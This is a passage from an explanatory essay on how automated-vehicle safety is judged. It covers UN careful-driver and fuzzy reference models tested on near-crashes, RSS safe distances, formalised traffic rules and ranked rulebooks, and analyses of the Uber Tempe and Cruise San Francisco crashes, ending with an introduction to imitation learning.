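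4 × proactive score, if the critical score is 0, and
4 + 2 × critical score, if it is above 0.

At the speeds in the example, the proactive score starts to rise when the distance falls below 85 metres and reaches 1 at 57 metres. The critical score starts to rise below 20 metres and reaches 1 at 16 metres. So this driver brakes gently for a distant cut-in and harder for a close one, always 0.75 seconds after seeing the need to brake.

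The table shows both models applied to the example, with the other car moving sideways at 1 metre a second. All gaps are measured from the moment that car first moves.

| | Careful-driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the reaction | The other car is 0.375 m off its lane centre | The other car is on course to enter the path |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Gap lost before braking | 15.2 m | 7.5 m |
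| Gap lost while matching speeds | 9.5 m | At least 10.6 m |
| Smallest gap that avoids a crash | 24.7 m | About 18 m |

The fuzzy driver model brakes less hard but needs a smaller gap, because it starts braking about three-quarters of a second earlier. The main text of the regulation also contains a binding rule for cut-ins, based on the time to collision when the other car's tyre is 0.3 metres over the line. In this example, the rule requires the automated car to avoid a crash if the gap was at least 23.3 metres. The regulation therefore gives three different minimum gaps for the same cut-in, and a manufacturer whose car crashed from a gap of 20 metres could cite two of them in its defence.

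### Testing the models on 38 near-crashes

In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) could find no earlier test of either model on real emergencies. They took their emergencies from SHRP2, an American study that used cameras and radar to record the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. A search of its database found 685 dangerous cut-ins. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of them and kept 51, leaving out distracted drivers, traffic jams and cases in which the driver swerved. Olleja and colleagues dropped 13 more because the video was poor or they couldn't tell when the driver had reacted.

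For each of the remaining 38 events, they traced the other car's path from the video, frame by frame. They then ran a *counterfactual simulation*, which replays a real event with one thing changed, and in this case they removed the driver's reaction. From the moment the driver had begun to slow down, the simulated car kept its speed until one of the models triggered the brakes, while the other car followed its original path. When the simulated car didn't brake, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

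The careful-driver model crashed in three of those 24. It did not brake in four of the 38 events, none of which led to a crash. In the other 34, it braked later than the real driver 27 times, and the median delay was half a second. The three crashes happened when the other car moved sideways unusually fast. The real drivers braked in time, but the model always takes 1.15 seconds to respond after the other car leaves the wandering zone, however abruptly that car moves.

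The fuzzy model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 events. The median was 0.7 seconds early, and in five events the model braked more than 2 seconds early. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. The formula can cause this early braking. In the earlier example, if the slower car were 50 metres ahead and drifting sideways at only 0.3 metres a second, it would take 5.7 seconds to enter the faster car's path. The faster car would need about 6 seconds to get past, so the model would brake at 4 metres per second squared for a driver who might just be wandering within her lane.

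The real drivers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane in 63 percent of events, compared with 35 percent for the careful-driver model and 71 percent for the fuzzy model. They evidently responded to something before the car crossed the line, though not to every small movement.

The real drivers had a perfect record because the researchers chose near-crashes, which are by definition events in which the driver avoided crashing. The original search also found three crashes, so real drivers do sometimes fail. The timing comparison may also be slightly biased against the careful-driver model. Olleja and colleagues counted a real driver as reacting once she was slowing at 0.2 metres per second squared, which may only mean that she had lifted her foot off the accelerator. Mattas and colleagues put the deceleration from lifting off the accelerator at 0.4 metres per second squared.

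Neither point excuses the three crashes. Two-thirds of the real drivers were under 35, and there is no reason to think they were especially competent or careful, so a model of a careful driver should do at least as well as they did.

Olleja and colleagues attribute both models' errors to the lack of a term for urgency, meaning how soon the other car will be in the way. They suggest adding that car's sideways speed, or the time until it arrives. In his doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), Olleja proposes a definition of when a lane change begins that uses sideways speed as well as position. The drivers in the videos probably couldn't have said that they were responding to sideways speed. But researchers could identify it by comparing the drivers with a formula that left it out, and an engineer can add it in one line.

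### Should the yardstick be more careful than people are?

Mattas and colleagues expected their fuzzy model to brake early, and regard this as its main advantage. The careful-driver model either does nothing or brakes as hard as it can, whereas a defensive driver who sees trouble developing slows down a little, which may prevent an emergency. Mattas and colleagues compared the two models with the regulation's own cut-in rule and a set of safe-distance rules from the company Mobileye, using drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, anticipation greatly reduced the number of situations that counted as unpreventable, and the fuzzy model sorted situations best of the four. UNECE later added the fuzzy model to the regulation.

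The designers of the fuzzy model evaluated it themselves, using everyday traffic. Olleja and colleagues object that such data can't show how a model behaves in an emergency. They also point out that, in the same German recordings, the fuzzy model often braked for cars that never left their lane. Passengers in an automated car would find such braking tiresome, and drivers behind might not expect it.

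However, the fuzzy model is used only to classify crashes as preventable or not, so a model that brakes too readily in simulation does not make a real car do the same. A more serious objection is that the model might avoid a crash by luck. Suppose another car drifts slightly within its lane, then swerves across two seconds later. The fuzzy model has already slowed down because of the drift, so it avoids the crash. A careful human would have ignored the drift and might have crashed. The model would therefore classify the crash as preventable, although for a human it was not.

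The model's strictness makes it wrong as a description of a careful human, but may be welcome if the aim is to make automated cars safer. UNECE itself expects automated cars to avoid some crashes that people could not. But if a regulation's stated standard is "as good as a careful human" and the test it uses is stricter, it requires more than its wording suggests. The near-crash study can't settle how often this would matter, because it included no events in which a careful human crashed. Its researchers call for testing on real crashes as well.

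The fuzzy scores are also useful whether or not they match human judgement. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran physical tests of cut-ins and found that the model could rank the preventable ones by difficulty. A tester with time for only a few trials can use this ranking to choose a suitable range of difficulty.

### Starting the clock at surprise

Waymo's engineers have proposed a model in which the driver reacts to surprise rather than to the crossing of a fixed threshold. They call it NIEON, for a *non-impaired road user with their eyes on the conflict*. In Olleja and colleagues' summary, the simulated driver has expectations about what others will do, and she responds when events contradict those expectations and she has to revise them.

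This would add some of the missing urgency. A car that swerves departs from a driver's expectations almost at once, while one that drifts does so gradually, so the reaction time can vary with the situation. It would also take context into account. Half a metre of drift is unsurprising from a truck that has been weaving for the last kilometre, but more surprising from a car that has kept straight.

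The drawback is that someone has to specify what the driver expected, which requires prediction. If an opaque network makes that prediction, the reason for a particular reaction is unreadable even if the rule for reacting is readable. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering the surprise-based approach for future benchmarks, but they did not test it on their 38 near-crashes, so their study does not directly compare it with the two UN models.

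Both NIEON and the regulation's models assume a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, though NIEON's name makes this more explicit. This benchmark excludes many of the drivers who crash.

### How long a driver takes to choose a gap

A driver making an unprotected left turn has to choose a gap in oncoming traffic, not react to something going wrong. The gap formula given earlier doesn't predict how long she will take to decide, or explain why she accepts a gap one day and refuses an identical one the next.

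Laboratory psychologists explain both with *evidence accumulation*. The idea is that a person gathers noisy impressions in favour of one option or the other until the total reaches a threshold. If *x* is the running total,

change in *x* = *A* × (time elapsed) + random noise,

where *A* is positive when the impressions favour going and negative when they favour waiting. The driver goes if *x* reaches an upper threshold and waits if it reaches a lower one. Noise explains why identical gaps lead to different choices, and a larger *A* makes for quicker and more consistent ones.

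Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, applied this theory to drivers turning left. The drivers were more likely to accept larger gaps. They also took longer to respond when the oncoming car was further away in time, perhaps because they used the extra time available. The car's distance had no such effect. Under the simplest version of the theory, a large gap should instead produce a quick decision, because it is strong evidence for going. Zgonnikov and colleagues used a more general version, in which the evidence or the thresholds can change while the driver is deciding, and it explained the choices they observed.

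Such a model can estimate the chance that a driver will accept a five-second gap, which is useful for forecasting what other drivers will do. It can't predict whether a particular driver will take a particular gap, and probably no formula could if the noise reflects real randomness in drivers' choices.

### A driver and a pedestrian at a crossing

All these formulas describe one road user reacting to another who does not react back. The UN models are tested against a car that follows a fixed path regardless of their response. At a crossing, however, the driver and the pedestrian watch and adjust to each other.

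Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried to model this exchange in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration of computational psychological theory*. Researchers often judge models of road users by the average distance between predicted and real paths, but a model can do well on that measure and still fail to reproduce a small movement that people on the street understand. Markkula and colleagues therefore began with five known behaviours and asked what a model had to contain to reproduce each one.

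In the simplest version of their model, people chose each movement for its value over the next half-second. Making progress raised that value, while being on a collision course, discomfort and breaking priority rules lowered it. The researchers then added theories from different branches of psychology and searched a wide range of settings for each combination. The table shows what each behaviour required.

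| Behaviour | What happens | What the model needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitating before a yielding car | The pedestrian slows before crossing | The simplest version |
| Accepting a yield early | The pedestrian sets off before the car has stopped | The simplest version, though it set off very early |
| Short-stopping | The driver brakes harder than necessary to let the pedestrian cross | A longer view of the future and a guess at how the pedestrian will respond |
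| Asserting priority | The driver speeds up to discourage the pedestrian | The same, with a modest effect |
| Hesitating before a car that isn't yielding | The pedestrian slows although the gap is long enough | Imperfect eyesight, in the version that produced the other four |

Short-stopping, or braking harder than needed to let a pedestrian cross, shows how the parts work together. The simulated driver is already slowing enough for the pedestrian to cross, and it is better for the driver if she starts soon. The worst outcome is that both wait. Following an idea from game theory, the driver assumes that each person expects the other to do what is best for themselves. The pedestrian has more reason to start if the car is clearly slowing, so the driver brakes harder to make her more likely to go. This behaviour appeared once the simulated driver could look further ahead and expect the pedestrian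 to react, without anyone programming in a signal that means "after you".

A model that looked only half a second ahead could not do this, even if the driver could guess at the pedestrian's intentions, because the benefit of braking harder came too late for the model to count it. The model needed both to look further ahead and to guess at those intentions, which may be part of why drivers find this hard to explain.

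The pedestrian's hesitation had a different cause. Markkula and colleagues gave her noisy eyesight and let her interpret what she saw by Bayes' rule, which combines uncertain observations with earlier ones. Suppose she needs 3 seconds to cross and the car seems to be 4 seconds away, but could equally well be 2.5 or 5.5. The average is still 4 seconds. But an extra second and a half gains her very little, while a second and a half less could kill her. In symbols, if *V*(*T*) is the value of setting off when the car is *T* seconds away,

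average of *V*(*T*) < *V*(average of *T*),

so it is sensible for her to slow down and look again. Random noise in the decision itself did not have this effect, because it made the simulated pedestrian speed up as often as slow down. What looks like timidity is a reasonable response to poor eyesight. It follows that a car which measures distance and speed precisely would have no need to hesitate in this way, but would still have to expect it from people.

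Finding settings that can produce a behaviour is a weak test of a model, particularly when the researchers have chosen the behaviours in advance. Markkula and colleagues therefore added evidence accumulation and narrowed down the candidates using 7,200 crossing decisions by 60 people in a virtual-reality simulator. They then tested the final model on a second experiment with 32 pairs of participants, whose data they had not used to build it, and it predicted how the encounters turned out. This is much better evidence than the original five behaviours, though it still comes from simulators, where misjudgements put nobody in physical danger.

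The researchers stress how complex the model had to be to handle a single pedestrian and a single car. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, a study of how drivers negotiate with each other, concludes from their work that simple models of rational choice can't solve the problem. A person can still read each part of the model and remove it to see what it does, which is how the researchers produced the table above. It is harder to predict from the parts how they will behave together, so the researchers had to run the simulations to find out.

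### Who chooses the careful driver

The next UN rules may not prescribe a formula. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which covers automated driving systems more generally, treats the competent and careful driver as a general idea for comparison. Each manufacturer would explain how it defines that driver and allow for differences between countries. It could use a reference driver model, compare its car with data on real drivers' behaviour, or combine several methods, and the guidance would not rank these methods. A manufacturer that used data from real drivers would have to select and interpret it appropriately.

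The existing models disagree so much that it is sensible not to make one of them compulsory, but this lets manufacturers choose which model their systems are compared with. In the earlier cut-in example, a company that chose the careful-driver model would have to avoid a crash from 25 metres, and one that chose the fuzzy model from 18. An authority would have to understand the formulas well enough to ask why a company had picked the easier model.

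Each formula covers only a small part of driving. The UN models brake for one vehicle on a motorway and can't steer. The drivers in Zgonnikov's study were choosing a gap, and the driver and pedestrian in Markkula's model adjusted only their speed. Within these limits, the formulas capture a good deal of what drivers do without explaining it, such as braking harder than necessary to show someone they can cross. But a driver who wants to turn left while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van hides the far lane has to handle several of these problems at once, and none of these models was built to determine which one matters most.

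## Where do written driving rules fail?

Engineers use a reference driver model to judge one kind of crash in a simulator, whereas a car that drives by written rules needs rules that cover everything it meets on the road. Such rules fail in four main ways. A rule may contain a number that nobody can choose without judgement, or a vague term such as "reasonable" or "safe gap". Two rules may conflict, or the car may meet a situation that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

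### Choosing the numbers in a safe distance

The law in many countries requires drivers to take reasonable care not to harm others, a principle called the duty of care. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of Mobileye, tried to express this principle mathematically in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is the set of safe-distance rules that Mattas and colleagues later compared with their fuzzy model. It starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not seize the right of way, take care where you can't see far, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

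To make the first of these exact, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider the worst that could reasonably happen when one car follows another. The car in front brakes hard. The car behind takes some time to respond, and may even be speeding up during that time, before it brakes to a stop. The safe distance is the smallest gap from which it still avoids a collision:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*B*,

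or zero if this comes out negative. The table explains the symbols and gives two sets of values for cars travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h).

| Symbol | Meaning | Cautious values | Bold values |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁ | Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| *v*₂ | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| *ρ* | Time the car behind takes to respond | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Most it might accelerate during that time | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
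| *b* | Least it will brake afterwards | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| *B* | Most the car in front might brake | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| *d* | Safe distance | 56.5 m | 12.8 m |

With the cautious values, the car behind covers 21 metres before it brakes, by which time it is doing 22 metres a second. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The car in front also moves on while it is stopping, by 25 metres, so the gap has to be 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. With the bold values, the same calculation is 10.25 + 27.56 − 25 = 12.8 metres. (The published proof assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*. The formula still works when they are equal, because the car in front brakes first and so is never the faster of the two.)

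The cautious gap is 2.8 seconds at this speed and the bold one is 0.64 seconds, yet both follow correctly from the same rule. Most of the difference comes from the assumption about how hard the following car can brake. Changing *b* from 4 to 8 metres per second squared cuts the cautious distance to 26.3 metres, while halving the response time only cuts it to 40.4 metres. But a car that can reliably brake at 8 metres per second squared on dry tarmac can't do so on ice, so somebody also has to decide when the road is dry enough to assume the higher value.

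*B* is harder still to choose, because it depends on the front car's brakes, which the car behind cannot measure. Police in Tempe, Arizona, calculated that an SUV in a crash described below could have braked at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. If such a car braked fully with a follower exactly 56.5 metres behind, and the follower did everything the cautious values allow, they would collide at about 17 km/h. A larger *B* removes this risk but lengthens the gap. If *B* is infinite, the follower has to treat every car in front as though it were standing still, which requires a gap of 81.5 metres in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under this rule.

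They therefore want regulators to set the values, with different ones allowed for human drivers, automated cars and bad weather. That seems sensible, since manufacturers have an incentive to pick values that let their cars drive faster. But the formula still depends on a judgement about what is reasonable, which a regulator has to make in advance for everyone instead of leaving it to each driver.

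Once someone has chosen the numbers, the rule does rule out some collisions. When the gap becomes unsafe, the car may carry on for *ρ* seconds without accelerating harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again, and if it stops before then, it must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided the car in front doesn't brake harder than *B* or reverse. They show that each unsafe spell ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the car at a standstill. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) develops formal safety theorems for the same model, one for cars travelling in the same direction and another for cars meeting head-on.

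A guarantee of this kind is attractive because testing by driving is so slow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its planner causes at most one death in a billion hours, and would have to start again whenever it changed the software. But the guarantee covers only planning, and it does not rule out every crash. A car surrounded by other cars cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. The planner also needs correct measurements, so a proof about gaps cannot prevent a crash if the sensors miss the car in front.

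### Turning traffic law into logic

A regulator could specify a following distance, but many terms in traffic law are harder to define. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes a California law that requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to exercise "all due care" and slow down, or do whatever else is necessary to keep the pedestrian safe. A programmer can write "slow down" as a rule, but the rest of the law leaves the driver to work out what the situation requires, and a court may decide afterwards whether she got it right.

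Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, complain that traffic rules are too fuzzy for a machine to follow. They translated the rules for dual carriageways into *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and tested the result on a public dataset. In this notation, a rule about red lights might read

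G(red → ¬enter),

where G means "always", the arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". A program can check a recorded drive against this formula moment by moment, or reject a planned path that would break it.

Linear temporal logic can express the order of events but not how long they last. A rule such as "signal for at least three seconds before changing lanes" therefore needs metric temporal logic, an extension that attaches time limits to the operators. *TR2MTL* (2024) lists the rules that researchers had already translated by hand from German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, including rules for junctions, motorways, overtaking and safe distances. Translating rules by hand takes skill and time, so *TR2MTL* uses a language model to produce the formulas automatically. Traffic law also has many exceptions, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception,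 Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites work on checking a car's compliance when exceptions apply.

Translation makes the structure of a rule exact without making its terms exact. "Always keep a safe distance" becomes

G(gap ≥ *d*),

and someone still has to define *d*, which leads back to the choice of numbers in RSS. "Do not pull out unless it is safe" is worse, because "safe" may depend on the oncoming car's speed, the weather, the view and whether the other driver has noticed. A court can take all of this into account after an accident, including facts that nobody had thought to mention in the law. A programmer has to list the relevant facts beforehand.

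An exact definition also classifies nearly identical gaps differently. With the cautious values, a gap of 56.6 metres is safe and one of 56.4 metres is dangerous, though no driver could tell them apart. The fuzzy model used in the UN regulation reduces this problem by allowing a gap to be partly unsafe, but its designers still had to decide which gaps count as partly unsafe.

### The argument over a digital highway code

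*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) describes how to build a machine-readable version of the whole highway code. The researchers first separate a rule's requirements about space, such as which part of the road must be empty, from its requirements about time, such as what a driver must do first. They then draw the rule as a diagram of behaviours and convert it into a *timed automaton*, a set of states with clocks that control when the system may pass from one state to another. A left turn might have the states "approaching", "waiting" and "turning", and the car could pass from "waiting" to "turning" only if the oncoming lane was free.

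The spatial part uses a logic with symbols for the stretch of road a car occupies and the free space directly in front of it. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) outlines a plan to give simulated drivers rules in this form and then apply *model checking*, in which a program searches the possible sequences of states for one that breaks a stated requirement.

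The main benefit would be finding mistakes early. Researchers could run several rules together and find any conflicts before a real car had to obey them. They could also check whether a car that obeyed the whole code would drive safely. If every manufacturer used the same code, an investigator could look up what a car should have done.

One objection is that the meaning of reasonable care keeps changing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves say it depends on shifting social norms, which courts gradually clarify by ruling on past accidents. An official would have to make each of those changes to a digital code explicitly. Another objection is that a car that obeyed the code to the letter would surprise drivers who follow customs such as the Pittsburgh left.

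These objections have little force against rules that are already exact, such as those for traffic lights, speed limits and priority signs. They matter more for vague rules, where the state would have to publish a number that it now leaves to drivers and judges. A government that published a minimum gap for left turns would be admitting that it accepts some risk. Officials might not want to admit this, but the public would then have a specific number to object to.

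### Ranking rules that conflict

Exact rules can still contradict one another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example of a conflict they took care to avoid. If a driver had to speed up a little whenever another car approached fast from behind, and the car in front of her braked at the same moment, she would have to accelerate and brake at once. In the basic version of RSS, each nearby car only sets an upper limit on her acceleration, so she can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. This doesn't work for rules of different kinds, such as one about staying in lane and another about getting to the destination.

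In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used on the driverless cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly a possible outcome would violate it, for example by counting the seconds the car would spend over the lane line. In the simplest case, where every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two paths on the highest-ranked rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

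In a rulebook that ranks safety first, no saving in time can outweigh even a small increase in danger. Many planners instead add up penalties, so a large enough saving in time can outweigh the added danger. A ranked rulebook is also easy to read. Anyone can see whether "maintain clearance from pedestrians" comes above "obey the speed limit", and object if it doesn't.

But strict priority can also produce odd behaviour. Suppose a car follows three rules, ranked in this order: avoid collisions, stay in lane, reach the destination quickly. If a delivery van is parked in the lane, the car will wait behind it until the van's driver comes back. If the last two rules are swapped, the car will cross the line to save one second behind a cyclist. Most people would want the car to wait a little and then go round. An engineer can get this by ranking a new rule above "stay in lane", such as "do not wait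 more than 30 seconds behind a stationary vehicle". But this adds another number that somebody has to choose, and the rule needs exceptions, since the vehicle may be waiting at a red light or may be a school bus letting children off.

Engineers don't have to rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that two rules can have equal priority, or no defined priority relative to each other, and gives an example with six rules in which neither of two important ones outranks the other. Leaving two rules unranked is honest if nobody knows which matters more. However, when one path does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, the car has to take one of them, and the rulebook doesn't determine which.

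### The puddle and the oncoming lane

Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's AI team, thinks software should learn such priorities from human driving. In the conference talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) said Tesla had once preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but had found human values very difficult to put into code. Even braking for an obstacle involves a preference between braking late to save time and braking early for a smoother ride, and the right compromise depends on the speed and the situation.

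Elluswamy's best-known example is a large puddle on a two-way road. The car can drive through it or go round it in the oncoming lane, which cars should normally stay out of. Elluswamy argued that it is hard to write down how unpleasant a puddle is compared with the risk of meeting oncoming traffic. Yet anyone looking at his video could see that the car should go round. In a post reported by the Tesla news site Teslarati, he called such choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person rather than several.

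He also explained that the choice was obvious because the car had a long view and nothing was coming. That explanation is close to a rule, and an engineer could make it more precise with RSS, which has a formula for cars that meet head-on. If both cars are doing 10 metres a second, take 1 second to respond, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time and then brake at 4, each needs 29 metres to stop. The car going round the puddle would therefore have to stay at least 58 metres from any oncoming car until it was back in its own lane, and would have to allow for cars it couldn't yet see. A rulebook could put that requirement first, "avoid deep puddles" second and "stay in lane" third, and a car with those rules would go round the puddle in Elluswamy's video.

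The difficulty he describes is greater if the engineer uses costs. The car should go round if

*pL* < *c*,

where *p* is the chance of a head-on crash, *L* is how bad the crash would be and *c* is how bad it is to drive through the puddle. If *p* is one in ten million, going round is right only if one head-on crash is less bad than ten million puddles. Few people would know how to answer that, and the answer changes if the puddle hides a pothole or a cyclist is about to get soaked. A ranking avoids this particular comparison, but somebody still has to say how deep a puddle must be to justify changing lanes, and to add the cyclist.

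So priorities can be written, but people have to supply them. A learned system also gets its priorities from people, both the drivers in its training data and the engineers who choose the data. Elluswamy said that his team keeps only part of what Tesla's cars record, using automatic triggers to pick out rare events. The choice of triggers affects what the network learns about puddles, though nobody can look up what it has learned. Written priorities are easier to inspect and dispute, but learned ones may cover many more situations, which is an advantage if the alternative is writing thousands of special cases.

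Elluswamy works for a company that sells the learned system, and he illustrated his talk mostly with clips in which it did well. He gave no figures for how often it chose badly. Some of the clips also show problems of perception rather than values. In one, the car waited for the last of several chickens to cross the road. In another, it backed up and drove round some geese that were standing still. The rule "wait for animals that are crossing" is simple, but it is hard to tell from the way a bird stands whether it is going to cross, and ranking priorities doesn't help with that.

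### A pedestrian with changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's data.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how Uber's software labelled each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions. The software predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it had to make a new prediction without information about which way the object was moving.

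| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
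| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough, because the designers had made no allowance for jaywalkers, and the software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. If it had applied the label and kept it, though, it could still have predicted her crossing from her measured speed.

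A human driver would not have needed to work out what she was, because people seem to recognise a hazard by what it might do to them, as the moose example showed, and she was moving steadily across the road into the car's path. Uber's software could have calculated her path from the positions it had, but the rule about changed labels made it ignore them.

More rules applied once the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber's engineers added this delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the software was to brake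 as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it was to sound an alert and slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe.

Under those limits, the car's brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted force, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h, and even if it had started braking at once, it would have slowed by only about 13 km/h.

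The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors, so written rules were only part of the problem. The NTSB also notes that pedestrians regularly cross outside crosswalks. Uber's engineers could easily have foreseen a jaywalker, but they apparently hadn't worked out how their rules would combine when one appeared.

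The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which was simpler than Uber's software, might have saved the woman, but Uber's software switched it off whenever Uber's software was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

The mistakes were also easy to correct once investigators had found them. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and later removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software identified a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, which suggests the delay was less necessary than its engineers had thought.

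### Pulling over with a person under the car

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, dragging her about 6 metres.

The car was following its instructions for what to do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact had occurred and how severe it seemed. It registered this collision as a side impact, which called for pulling over. According to Cruise's blog post summarising an outside investigation, a map error also contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

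The Cruise car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before anyone in the company's remote assistance centre could intervene. Clearing the road often makes sense after a minor bump, and Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. The car reached 12 km/h, then stopped because one of its wheels was slipping. The software still had not detected the trapped woman. Without the wheel slip, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

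Koopman based his account on two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultants Exponent. Exponent's engineers conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Such a driver doesn't need a rule about people under cars, because she knows that someone who was in front of her a second ago must still be nearby.

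Both the written rules and the car's learned prediction software failed in the crash. When the pedestrian first walked across the car's lane, in a crosswalk, the car more than doubled its speed because the software predicted that she would be gone in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's law on due care. But she did leave the lane as predicted, and the law lets a driver protect a pedestrian by means other than slowing down, so a lawyer could argue either side. NHTSA, the federal agency for vehicle safety, also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

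The software then predicted that the pedestrian and the other driver's car were on paths that could meet, but it did not consider a collision between them. Cruise wrote in its blog post that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. Koopman, citing Exponent's report, says the Cruise car would have missed her completely if it had started braking when she entered its lane. She entered the lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and the braking command came about half a second later.

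Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian whom another car had thrown under the vehicle, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Nobody would have written a rule for that, but Koopman replies that the engineers didn't need to foresee the exact chain of events. They could have required the car to establish where every nearby person was, including underneath it, before it moved after a collision, and to wait for remote staff if it couldn't. This would leave more cars stopped in traffic after trivial bumps, but that seems a minor drawback.

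Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and said the update would have kept the car where it was. Koopman's broader rule would cover accidents nobody has imagined yet, but a car can follow it only if its software detects that it has lost track of someone. In San Francisco, the software stopped tracking the woman properly just before the impact, and a side camera showed her legs while the car was dragging her.

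## How do learned systems acquire what nobody wrote down, and why are they hard to read?

Nobody at Cruise had written a rule for a person trapped under the car, and no company can write rules for everything that happens on a road. The main alternative is to record people driving and train a neural network to imitate them. A driver then doesn't have to explain how she judges a gap in traffic, because the recordings show which gaps she took and which she let pass.

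### Copying a driver frame by frame

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce the recorded actions of human drivers. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, works like this:

1. A car records what its cameras see and what the driver does with the wheel and pedals, perhaps ten times a second.
2. The network turns one recorded scene into an action by combining the numbers in the image with adjustable numbers called *weights*. The weights start out random, so the first actions are useless.
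3. A *loss function* measures how far this action is from the driver's, for example by squaring the difference.
4. A training program works out, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would increase or reduce the loss, and moves it a little in the better direction.
5. The program repeats this over millions of scenes.

If the driver turned the wheel 4 degrees and the network's output was 1 degree, the loss is (4 − 1)² = 9. After one adjustment to the network's weights, the output might be 1.1 degrees, and the loss falls to about 8.4. Nobody labels the movement as steering round a pothole. But if potholes often come before such movements, the network will come to respond to something about potholes.

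The choice of loss function affects what the network learns. Suppose that half the drivers who meet a certain gap pull out at 20 km/h and the other half wait. A network trained to minimise the average squared difference between its speed and the drivers' speeds would choose 10 km/h and creep into the path of the oncoming car, which none of the drivers did. Developers can avoid this by having the network give a probability to each of several paths and then pick one.

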